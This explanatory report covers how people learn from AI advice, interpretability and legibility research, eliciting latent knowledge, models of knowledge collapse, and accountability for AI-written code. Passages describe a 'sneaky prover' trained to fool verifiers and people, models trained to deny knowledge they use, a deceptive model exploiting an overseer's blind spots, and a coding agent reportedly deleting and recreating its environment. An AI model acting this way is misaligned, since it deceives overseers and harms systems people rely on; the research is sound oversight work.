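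Professional Go players hardly improved in the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, when they could study its moves but had to guess at the reasons. They improved markedly after the public release of Leela Zero in October 2017. The program listed candidate moves, estimated the chance of winning after each, and showed how play might continue. The improvement came in each player's first 50 moves, with little or none later in the game.

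South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military, where they have little access to Go programs, so players who were serving provided a natural comparison. Shin and colleagues found no similar improvement among them. These players could also enter at most one tournament a month, so lack of practice may explain part of the difference.

The researchers conclude that people learn from an AI system's reasoning and not from its moves alone. "Reasoning" is a generous term here, since a winning chance and a likely continuation don't explain why a move is good. Leela Zero also let players explore any position as often as they liked, which AlphaGo's published games did not. A player could try her own move, see her estimated chance of winning fall, and look at the reply that caused the drop. Being able to test moves this way may have mattered as much as anything the program displayed.

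She could also simply have memorised the answers. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, tested this with 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. Decision quality had changed little for 66 years before it rose. If players had merely memorised the program's best moves, the improvement should have disappeared in three situations:

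| Situation | Why memory should not help | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The player's move differs from the program's best move | The player is not copying that move | Quality still rose |
| The game has passed move 20 | By then, 99% of games have reached a sequence never seen before | Quality still rose, up to about move 50 |
| The opponent has just departed from the program's line | The memorised sequence no longer applies | Quality still rose |

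These tests are good evidence that players did more than recite sequences. They are weaker evidence of understanding, because a player may remember the program's second choice, or learn that an early attack usually works and use it in new positions without knowing why. Shin and colleagues claim only that memorisation can't fully explain the gains.

There is also evidence that players copy AI moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes how researchers replayed three centuries of games and found that a modern program's choices matched the human moves much more often from 2017 onward. The news article *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think* reports that players now train to reproduce AI moves as closely as possible, even when they don't understand the reasoning behind them.

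*Computers and chess masters*, a review of the research, reports that younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Professionals seem to have learned more than a list of moves, but nobody has shown that they learned the reasons behind them.

An experiment with a simpler game comes closer to testing that. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), 1,155 people played a game in which they chose ten moves through a network of gains and losses. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. Only one of the 600 people in all-human groups discovered it, but a learning program found it within five minutes.

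In 15 other groups, the first generation of players included three copies of the program. Later generations had only human players, who could watch and imitate players from the generation before. In nine of the groups, people were still using the strategy in the last generation. About 30% to 50% of players in each generation mentioned accepting losses on purpose when they described how they had played, so these players could state the idea as well as use it.

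Brinkmann and colleagues argue that such a strategy will last if people rarely discover it on their own, can learn it easily and can see that it works better. Their game met all three conditions, since the strategy fits in one sentence and every player saw the scores. The start-up order that the shop's payment code depends on is also easy to learn, but the engineer has no score from which to learn that she is missing something.

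### Explanation as a conversation

Kim and colleagues propose agentic interpretability, in which a language model uses its understanding of the user to teach her about itself. The model takes the initiative over several turns instead of waiting for questions. For example, the agent might notice that the engineer understands payment requests but has never asked about start-up, and tell her the start-up order before she approves the change.

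The proposal also covers ideas that people don't yet have. In a hypothetical example, a chess model detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, sets her puzzles slightly beyond her current ability and answers her questions. This would add the back-and-forth that the four grandmasters lacked. The paper proposes a direction for research and doesn't test a method.

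Such methods will be difficult to test. Kim and colleagues suggest checking whether a person can predict the model's judgement of new cases. Suppose the engineer wants to learn which changes the agent rates as risky. She predicts its ratings of 20 unfamiliar changes and gets 11 right. After talking with the agent, she gets 16 out of another 20 right. The conversation may have taught her something, but she might have improved just as much by reading 20 examples instead.

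A colleague could do that for comparison, but he would bring different knowledge, and the agent would have a different conversation with each new person. The researchers call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop" because the person's replies are part of the method, so the method changes with the person. They suggest using language models as stand-ins for people in early tests. This would be cheap, but an explanation that works for a model may baffle the engineer.

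The agent may also describe itself incorrectly, even when it is cooperative. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to explain the grammar. And if the engineer learns something in a private conversation, her colleagues have nothing to inspect. The researchers therefore propose that the model write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, which others can check and correct.

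The most serious objection is that the method helps a deceptive model, because a model that knows what the engineer tends to overlook also knows which faults she will miss. Kim and colleagues have cooperative models in mind, but they suggest questioning a possibly deceptive one while researchers alter its internal workings, so that it has to keep its answers consistent with what they can see. They leave this idea, like the chess tutor, for others to test. An easier first step is to ask the model what it was doing and check the answer, which gives a baseline that any more elaborate method should beat.

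### Words for what a machine means

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim coined new words to keep people and models from using the same word for different things. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added a list for the new word and used examples of the concept to adjust only those numbers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If the new word stands for the model's concept of a good answer, a person can use it to ask for answers with more or less of that quality without assuming that the model's concept matches her own.

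In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues taught models new words for qualities such as flattery and incorrectness, then asked the models what the words meant. To check each description, they put it into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the model behaved the same way.

Some of the descriptions that passed this test would not help a person. They use words that seem unrelated to the concept but have much the same effect on the model, which the researchers call machine-only synonyms. Someone who learned such a synonym could control the model without understanding it any better. The test shows only that a description works on the model, so a separate test is needed to check whether a person has learned something from it.

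### Answers written for a checker

A person may not need to learn the model's concepts if she can check its answers. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), by Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, tried to train a model to write solutions that a weaker reader could check. They used school-level maths problems with known answers and gave models three roles:

| Role | What training rewards |
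|---|---|
| Verifier, a smaller model | Telling correct solutions from incorrect ones |
| Helpful prover | Correct solutions that the verifier accepts |
| Sneaky prover | Incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts |

The sneaky prover finds arguments that fool the verifier, the verifier learns to reject them, and the helpful prover has to write solutions that the stricter verifier will still accept. The main result was that, after several rounds, people with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though nobody had trained the models on those people's judgements. But they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same training also produced a model that was good at fooling people.

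Training a model for legibility improved its accuracy only about half as much as training it solely to get the right answer. But the model trained solely for correctness wrote solutions that were harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. Whether legibility justifies the lower accuracy depends on how the answers are checked. If a program can check every answer, an engineer might as well use the more accurate model. If the engineer has to decide which answers to accept, being able to spot the wrong ones may help more than having extra correct ones.

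Current models are far better at maths than those in the experiment, but the trade-off has reappeared. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model in 2025 by rewarding correct answers, the model's reasoning became hard to read and mixed several languages. Rewarding the model for keeping to one language made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. Later that year, for DeepSeekMath-V2, the company used one model to grade proofs and trained another to write proofs that earned high grades. This is close to Kirchner's arrangement, but the goal was rigorous proofs rather than ones that people find easy to follow.

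The method also needs problems whose answers people already know. Nobody has a list of known answers for the questions on which a model knows more than its overseers, and those are the questions where a persuasive wrong answer does the most harm.

### What the model knows and what a person would believe

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked how people could get a truthful answer to a question they can't check. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but the owners see nothing wrong.

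Training the system to answer questions about the diamond would not obviously help. It might learn to report what it knows, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the screen would believe. The same problem could arise at the shop if someone trained a model to report whether customers had paid twice:

| What happened | What the shop's records show | A model that reports what it knows | A model that says what a person would believe |
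|---|---|---|---|
| One charge | One charge | "One" | "One" |
| Two charges | Two charges | "Two" | "Two" |
| Two charges, one missing from the records | One charge | "Two" | "One" |

In the first two rows, both models give the same answers, so training doesn't favor either one. In the third, the engineer believes the records and marks "one" as correct, so training on that example would penalize the truthful model. More examples of the same kind would make the problem worse, and more careful record-keeping would help only until the new records missed something too.

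Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways to favour the truthful model, such as penalising answers that need complicated calculations. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, and for each one they considered, they could describe a case in which it might fail. A method that usually works could still be useful, and most later research has aimed for one.

Burns and colleagues (2022), for example, searched inside language models for a signal that, like truth, takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* links the chess research to Burns's argument that such searches should still work on systems that know more than people do. However, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) showed that a search meant to find what is true, rather than what somebody believes, could instead pick up the opinion of a character mentioned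 in the text, because that opinion also reverses when the statement is negated.

In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use information, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. The researchers could often recover the secret, for instance by writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting it continue, or by examining its activations. This is real progress, but the researchers had planted the secrets themselves, so they knew when they had found them. METR's investigators had no known answer against which to check what GPT-5.6 Sol told them about the Hugging Face attack. The general problem still seems unsolved.

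### Explanations that survive a test

People can find an explanation convincing even when it contains no information about the model. One popular method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its decision. In 2018, Kim and her colleagues replaced a trained model's weights with random ones, which made its decisions meaningless, and the highlighted images looked virtually the same. Anyone convinced by the first set should have been just as convinced by the second. Kim blames the field for not setting a measurable goal, which would have exposed the problem years earlier.

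Whether people can make correct predictions from an explanation is a better test of it than whether they find it satisfying, but a wrong explanation can also lead to correct predictions. Suppose refunds at the shop sometimes fail, and the agent tells the engineer that they fail on Monday mornings because of heavy traffic. She predicts failures on the next four Mondays and is right each time. In fact, the refunds fail because the servers restart every Sunday night and two parts of the system sometimes start in the wrong order. Her predictions are correct because Monday mornings follow the restarts.

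She would find the mistake if she tried to fix the fault using the explanation. Adding capacity for Monday's traffic wouldn't stop the refunds from failing, and restarting the servers in the wrong order on a quiet Wednesday would make them fail. Because she can check a fault like this by restarting the servers, she doesn't need to know whether the agent was lying, mistaken or repeating what she already believed. The diamond's owners could also check, by opening the vault. The problem is hard when nobody can check directly, or when a failed test would itself do the damage.

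## How good AI advice can reduce what a society knows

Without an AI agent, the engineer at the online shop might have spent two days finding out why dropped connections led to double charges. She would have fixed her shop's code and learned something about payment systems that applies at other shops too. She might then have posted an explanation on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. With the agent, she gets the fix but doesn't learn the general lesson, so she has nothing to post. Using the agent is sensible for her, but if most programmers do the same, they will all have fewer explanations to look up.

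Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this worry mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They conclude that accurate AI advice can help everyone who uses it today and still shrink the knowledge they all depend on, in the worst case to nothing. Their working paper is purely theoretical, so it shows what could happen under certain assumptions, not how likely it is.

### Two kinds of knowledge

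In the model, people need two kinds of knowledge to do a task well. General knowledge, such as how payment systems behave when a connection drops, is the same for everyone and goes out of date as the world changes. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person's situation, such as a particular shop's code. For each kind, a person guesses a number and succeeds if the guess is within one unit of the truth.

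Her chance of success depends on the precision of her information, which is one divided by the variance of her error. Let G(x) be the chance of success at precision x. It rises from 0 towards 1, with smaller and smaller gains. Leaving out a constant, her expected payoff is

U = Δ_G · G(X) + Δ_X · G(X) · G(Y) − e^α / α

Here X is the precision of general knowledge and Y is the precision of her context-specific knowledge. Δ_G is the value of getting the general part right, and Δ_X is the extra value of getting both right. Context-specific knowledge has no value by itself, just as a doctor can't use a patient's symptoms to treat a disease without knowing how the disease works. The last term is the burden of her learning effort e, and α > 1 sets how steeply that burden rises.

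Her context-specific precision has three sources:

Y = 1/σ² + λ_I · e + τ_A

The first term, 1/σ², is how much she knows without effort or help. λ_I is how much she learns about her own case from a unit of effort, and τ_A is the accuracy of the AI's advice.

Her effort also adds a little to general knowledge, which changes from one period to the next as follows:

X(next) = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(X + λ_G · I · e)]

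λ_G is how much a unit of effort contributes to general knowledge, I is the size of the community that pools what it learns, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. With no effort at all, X shrinks every period. One person's contribution is too small to make a difference to her, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to work.

She increases her effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains her:

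Δ_X · G(X) · λ_I · g(Y) = e^(α−1)

The symbol g stands for the slope of G, or how much a little more precision improves her chances. Better AI advice raises Y, and the slope is flatter at higher Y, so further effort gains her less and she does less of it. More general knowledge makes her effort gain her more, so she does more of it, because G(X) multiplies the whole left side. For example, an engineer who understands databases gets more out of studying her own shop's database than one who doesn't.

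### When the common stock runs out

If people learn less today, there is less general knowledge tomorrow, which makes learning even less worthwhile. Whether this spiral can reduce general knowledge to zero depends on the elasticity of effort, ε = 1/(α−1). If the reward for effort falls by 1%, effort falls by about ε%.

The critical value of ε is 4. When X is close to zero, G(X) is proportional to the square root of X, so effort is proportional to X^(ε/2). The effort needed to replace outdated knowledge is proportional to X². If ε is above 4, effort shrinks faster than the need for it and a small stock of knowledge shrinks to zero, while if ε is below 4, a small stock grows back. The threshold depends on the model's particular formulas, and is higher, for example, if people can partly separate learning about their own case from contributing to general knowledge.

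When ε is above 4, the outcome depends on how accurate the AI is. Below a certain accuracy, a community can sustain a high level of general knowledge if it starts above a tipping point, which rises as the AI becomes more accurate. Above that accuracy, general knowledge falls to zero wherever the community starts. When ε is below 4, there is no such collapse, but more accurate AI still lowers the level at which general knowledge settles.

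An invented example can show the sizes involved. Suppose a task succeeds only if a person gets both parts right (Δ_X = 1 and Δ_G = 0). Let σ² = λ_I = 1, Σ² = 0.25, α = 1.2 and λ_G · I = 240,000, so that ε is 5. After general knowledge has settled, the chances of success are:

| AI accuracy τ_A | Context-specific part right | General part right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 68% | 95% | 65% |
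| 0.5 | 78% | 93% | 72% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 76% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 89% | 0% | 0% |

Welfare first rises with AI accuracy and then falls. Going from no AI to an accuracy of 0.5 adds about ten points to the context-specific part of welfare and subtracts only two from the general part. The next step adds six and subtracts seventeen, because advice that is already good has less room to improve and losing general knowledge does more harm as that knowledge becomes scarce. In this example, welfare is highest at an accuracy of about 0.6, and general knowledge cannot be sustained above about 1.1.

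The collapse takes time, and the first people to use the AI do very well. Suppose a community that has settled at the level in the first row suddenly gets AI advice with an accuracy of 1.5:

| Period | General knowledge X | General part right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3.90 | 95% | 65% |
| 1 | 3.90 | 95% | 84% |
| 2 | 2.07 | 85% | 75% |
| 3 | 1.45 | 77% | 68% |
| 4 | 1.13 | 71% | 63% |
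| 10 | 0.51 | 52% | 46% |

From the fourth period on, people are worse off than they were before AI. Nobody could do better by ignoring the advice, because they would face the same shortage of general knowledge without any help on their own case.

### How far to believe the result

The example also shows how extreme the collapse condition is. The advice cuts the reward for effort by 70%, and people cut their effort by 99.8%. Even at an elasticity of exactly 4, halving the reward would lead people to cut their effort by about 94%. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the result depends on this elasticity, which nobody has measured. They expect it to be low among doctors, lawyers and engineers, whose licences, reputations and legal liability give them other reasons to learn. Acemoglu and colleagues also say that compulsory medical training makes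 effort less elastic. A total collapse therefore seems unlikely in the established professions. A gradual loss is more plausible, because in the model it happens at any elasticity.

The model also contains no one whose job is to produce or maintain general knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, compares these missing people to grandmothers, who in human evolution helped raise children and pass on what they had learned. Experienced people teach and correct others for reasons that AI advice doesn't remove, such as reputation or the success of their apprentices. If even a few of them keep doing this, general knowledge can't fall to zero.

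Robbins is right that general knowledge won't fall to zero, but it could still settle at a low level. New experts also need people to learn from, and an engineer who lets an agent solve every payment problem for ten years will not have much to teach her successors. If too few people learn a subject, the community may lose its collective understanding of it.

Another doubtful assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists, as a counterexample, and machine-made mathematics could be another. Acemoglu and colleagues address this in an extension where AI supplies a fixed amount of new general knowledge each period. The stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it.

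That extension leaves the question open because it changes one thing at a time. In practice, progress that makes AI advice more accurate may also help AI discover more, and these two effects oppose each other. On the other hand, everyone in the model learns new general knowledge without effort as soon as it becomes public, but a proof that no mathematician has absorbed would add much less.

The assumption that advice is useless to someone without general knowledge may be the one that fits software worst. The engineer's agent stopped the double charges even though she could not explain how. When an agent does the whole job, its user can benefit without knowing how to interpret what it produces, at least until something goes wrong.

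In the main version of the model, the AI's accuracy is constant, as in the example above, where people go on getting the context-specific part right 89% of the time. Critics sometimes attribute a different mechanism to the model. Kallel and El Louadi, for example, write that the AI's recommendations get worse as general knowledge shrinks, and they propose to test the theory by looking for that decline. Failing to find it would be evidence against their version of the model but not against the original.

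### What has happened on public knowledge sites

The best evidence that people are sharing less comes from Stack Overflow. Kallel and El Louadi report a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The fall was measured against comparable sites and regions with restricted access to the chatbot, so a general decline in such sites is a less likely explanation. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less on subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

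Both findings fit the model, but they concern activity rather than knowledge. If most of the lost questions already had answers, the site has lost little. Programmers may also have moved their discussions to private chats and company wikis, which Kallel and El Louadi note the Stack Overflow study can't rule out. That would do little for the public stock of knowledge, since outsiders can't read a company's wiki, but it would mean that people are still learning.

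People might also use the time they save to work on harder problems and publish what they find. Field studies have found that AI makes workers more productive, but Kallel and El Louadi say these studies don't show what happens to shared knowledge. They suggest studying companies that introduce AI at different times and comparing how often their staff contribute to public sites before and after. Such a study should count the people who stop contributing as well as those who contribute less. Until someone does this, the wider claim remains a conjecture. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) describes it as researchers' speculation.

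### Illusions of understanding in science

The model applies less easily to scientists, because their job is to produce general knowledge and they get credit for publishing it. AI could still leave them knowing less than they think. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue that scientists may mistake an AI tool's output for their own understanding. Scientists may also believe they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can help to test, or think that a tool has no point of view when it reflects its data and its makers. Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists will produce more research while understanding less.

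They also worry that scientists will all come to study the same kinds of questions with the same methods. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* uses "knowledge collapse" for a related danger, in which people rely on AI systems whose output drifts towards the most typical part of what is known. Unlike Acemoglu's mechanism, this could happen even if everyone worked as hard as before.

Later evidence gives some support to the worry about narrowing. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but research that used AI covered a nearly 5% smaller range of topics. But the scientists chose whether to use AI, and those in crowded, data-rich fields may have had more use for it.

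There is also evidence on the other side. Ryu, in *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, lists among the criticisms of Acemoglu's model that AlphaFold stimulated laboratory experiments rather than replacing them. Ryu also summarises a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which the effect depends on how capable the AI is. A weak AI system does not change scientists' choices. A moderately capable one gives them a reason to choose less original questions, because other people can use AI to apply the answers. Scientists with a very capable one go further beyond existing knowledge than they would without it.

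None of this tests the central claim about illusions, because a count of topics shows what scientists study, not whether they overestimate how well they understand it. Someone could test that by asking scientists to rate their understanding of an AI-assisted result and then predict what would happen if they changed the experiment.

### Limiting accuracy or sharing more

In the model, the harm comes from advice that is too accurate, so Acemoglu and colleagues consider having a regulator add random errors to the AI's recommendations. The regulator would first block the advice altogether until people had rebuilt enough general knowledge. It would then allow advice up to a permanent cap on its accuracy, set at the level that is best in the long run. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that published the paper, calls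 this two-phase policy necessary, but Acemoglu and colleagues say in the paper that a community with enough general knowledge can skip the first phase.

This seems hard to enforce. Kallel and El Louadi argue that no developer wants to make its own product worse, that accuracy has too many dimensions for a regulator to define easily, and that countries would struggle to check one another's compliance. They think rules for particular professions, or warnings like those on medicines, would be more practical.

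The policy would also hurt people who need advice now. In the invented example, a cap at 0.6 would lower the first users' success rate from 84% to 76%, and a complete block would lower it to 65%. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an endless future, so a ban of any finite length doesn't affect their measure, even though patients could get worse diagnoses during it. If effort turned out to be much less elastic than the regulator assumed, the policy would have given people worse advice to prevent a collapse that would not have happened anyway.

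Sharing human knowledge more widely is a better policy. In the model, enlarging the community that pools its knowledge, I, always increases both general knowledge and welfare, because each person's effort reaches more people and what they learn makes further effort worthwhile. But the returns diminish. In very large communities, each tenfold increase in size raises the AI accuracy that general knowledge can survive by about the same amount. How people pool their knowledge matters too. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, find that replacing specialised local AI systems with a single global one makes people's long-run beliefs less accurate on at least one part of a subject.

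Robbins proposes that experienced practitioners regularly check AI output in their field and use the errors they find to improve standards and training material. This costs money, but it doesn't require anyone to withhold good advice, and it creates jobs deliberately producing general knowledge.

AI can also make sharing easier. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that it could help a developer turn a one-off repair into documentation that others can use. The shop engineer's agent could draft a public explanation of the double charges in a couple of minutes. But she would have to understand the repair to check the explanation, and that might take her the afternoon the agent had saved.

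## Who answers for the result, and what control requires

Suppose the shop's new payment code starts charging customers the wrong amount next spring. The finance director looks up which engineer approved the change and asks her what went wrong. She can say that the tests passed and that she skimmed the code for ten minutes, but she can't explain the fault. Whether it is fair to hold her responsible depends on what a responsible person has to know.

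### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the traditional view that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose between alternatives on the basis of those facts. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do in normal use, so an operator who switches it on knows what to expect and accepts responsibility. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

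Machines that learn while they operate don't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, and the building's owner used it as intended, so neither had enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap. He thinks society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the harm they do. Long before coding agents, he also discussed programs that evolve other programs, which put "an additional layer of machine-generated code" between programmers and their product.

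The engineer's position differs from that of the lift's owner because her payment code stays the same after the merge and she could have read it. Matthias dismisses adding a human checker, because nobody would need a diagnostic machine if an expert were available to check every diagnosis. That is true of a rural clinic without a pathologist but much less true of code, where an agent can still save time if a person spends an hour checking what would have taken her two days to write. Matthias also says that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons. A team whose agents produce twice as much as it can read may feel this describes it, but the company chose that level of output and therefore how much would go unread.

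### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give a better account of the engineer's case in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They developed it for weapons but meant it to apply to other systems too. They point out that a person in the loop may only press a button whenever a light comes on, so they set two necessary conditions for control, which Ratti later adapted for science.

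The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and people must be able to verify that it does. This covers what the system would do in different circumstances as well as what it has done so far. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it relied on snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The reasons need not be the operator's. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the traffic laws whatever its passenger would prefer. The reasons also need not be good ones, because a commander can be fully in control of an unlawful attack.

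The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person among those who design or use the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, two things. The first is what the system can do and what effects it may have. The second is that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody understands both things, so there is a responsibility gap even though everyone means well.

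| Condition | What the shop has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | The double charges stopped and the tests pass | Evidence of what the code does when a refund is half complete |
| Tracing: understanding the system | The agent's maker knows the agent's general habits, and the engineer knows the shop | A person who knows how this code behaves |
| Tracing: accepting the role | The engineer knows that people will come to her if it fails | Any reason for the agent's maker to feel answerable for one shop's refunds |

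Whether the engineer meets the condition depends on the meaning of "in a position to understand". She had the code, the training to read it and the power to reject it, which is enough on a generous reading. But that reading would include anyone who approves readable code without looking at it. A stricter reading would also require enough time. This seems closer to the purpose of the condition, which is to have somebody who is able and motivated to prevent harm.

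Responsibility can also come from an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. The engineer is at fault if she skimmed the code because she wanted to go home, but much of the fault is her manager's if he expected 12 approvals a day. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult. An agent that leaves the start-up order out of its summary makes the engineer's check harder, so its maker may share the responsibility.

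They acknowledge that the account leaves room for disagreement, because people must still decide which reasons are relevant and how reliably a system has to respond to them. Still, it gives the finance director better questions than "Who approved this?", such as who knew what the code might do and who gave that person the time to find out.

### Why an overseer can fail at the job

Even an engineer with enough time may do the job badly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate industrial processes because they consider operators unreliable, then leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator spends most of her time watching a process that runs well, and people are bad at this kind of watching. When the process fails, she has to take over in an unusual situation, using skills she has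 hardly practiced. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because they give operators the least practice.

Automation can still make a process safer overall. Suppose it cuts the failures that need human intervention from 100 a year to 10, but the share that people fail to fix rises from 10% to 50%. The number of unfixed failures still drops from 10 a year to 5. That is an improvement unless the remaining failures are much worse than the old ones. Bainbridge's operators might have only minutes to act, but the engineer can spend an afternoon reviewing a proposed change if her employer lets her.

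People also tend to accept an automated aid's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias. They overlook problems the aid doesn't flag and follow its recommendations even when other information shows they are wrong. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found that people with a very reliable but imperfect aid missed more of the events it failed to report than people without one did.

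However, following an aid that is usually right is often sensible, and someone who overrules it may introduce more errors than she removes. The bias also depends on working conditions. In a later experiment, the same researchers found fewer of these errors among people whom they held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Making the engineer answerable for her approvals may therefore lead her to check more carefully, but she still won't be able to understand 400 lines in ten minutes.

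The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish sees a danger in that answerability. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both stressed human error, although control had been spread across people, machines and organisations. The engineer could easily end up in this role, because the shop can truthfully say that a qualified person reviewed the code.

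But operators are sometimes at fault. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety procedures. She could be a convenient person to blame, as in Elish's crumple zone, and still deserve some of the blame.

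In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. The policies can then do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. If an agency assumes a person will catch an algorithm's mistakes, it may adopt one it would otherwise have rejected. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green wants it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

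A weak check can still be better than none, and Lange points out that the person may know something the system did not consider. Under Green's remedy, if agencies need evidence for algorithms but not for the human decisions those algorithms would replace, they may keep a worse procedure because nobody has to test it. This is a reason to test both. His criticism also applies less strongly to code review than to predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend, because the engineer can run the code and see what happens. The shop could easily run the test he recommends by having a colleague plant ten faults in proposed changes and count how many the reviewers find.

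### What the law and software projects require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is fairly demanding about what overseers of high-risk systems should know. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can, as appropriate and proportionate, properly understand their "relevant capacities and limitations", monitor them for anomalies and interpret their output correctly. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, although awareness alone may not do much to reduce it.

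These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An agent that writes a shop's payment code would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not protect the shop's customers even after those dates.

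The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer is therefore liable for damage caused by defective code even if nobody there read it. Courts can presume some of what the injured person has to show when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects in later updates that it controls.

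This fills part of Matthias's gap, since victims can get compensation even if nobody could have explained the fault. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so customers who paid twice would have to rely on other laws. It also excludes free and open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity.

Open-source projects have written their own rules for contributions made with AI. LLVM, which produces compilers, requires contributors to read and review everything an AI tool wrote before they submit it, and expects them to be able to answer questions about it. The Linux kernel's guidance allows AI tools, but only a person may add the line certifying that a contribution meets the project's legal terms, and that person takes full responsibility for the contribution. Some projects have refused AI-generated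 contributions altogether, including Gentoo, a version of Linux, in 2024 and QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, in 2025. Both were worried about copyright, and Gentoo was also worried about quality.

LLVM's rule is the closest to the tracing condition because it requires contributors to understand their code as well as sign off on it. It is hard to enforce, because when a maintainer asks why the code handles an error in a certain way, the contributor can pass the question to the agent and paste in its answer. Refusing all AI-written code avoids that problem but also loses good contributions, and maintainers can't always tell what an AI wrote.

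### Amazon's dispute over its outages

In March 2026, Amazon's online store had several serious outages in one week. One lasted six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts, and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", Fortune (2026) reports. A briefing note for an engineering meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning wide effects. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and said that safeguards for new uses of the technology were not yet fully established. The Financial Times saw the note, and Ars Technica carried the newspaper's report in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

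Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. According to Wharton, the company says that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that the root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not a fault in AI-written code. There had already been a similar dispute about Amazon's cloud business. Tech Brew (2026) describes a Financial Times report that a coding agent called Kiro caused a 13-hour outage in December after "deleting and then recreating" part of its environment. Amazon blamed people in a blog post. The Financial Times has also described the failure as an interruption to a cost calculator, which is much smaller than an outage of the whole cloud service.

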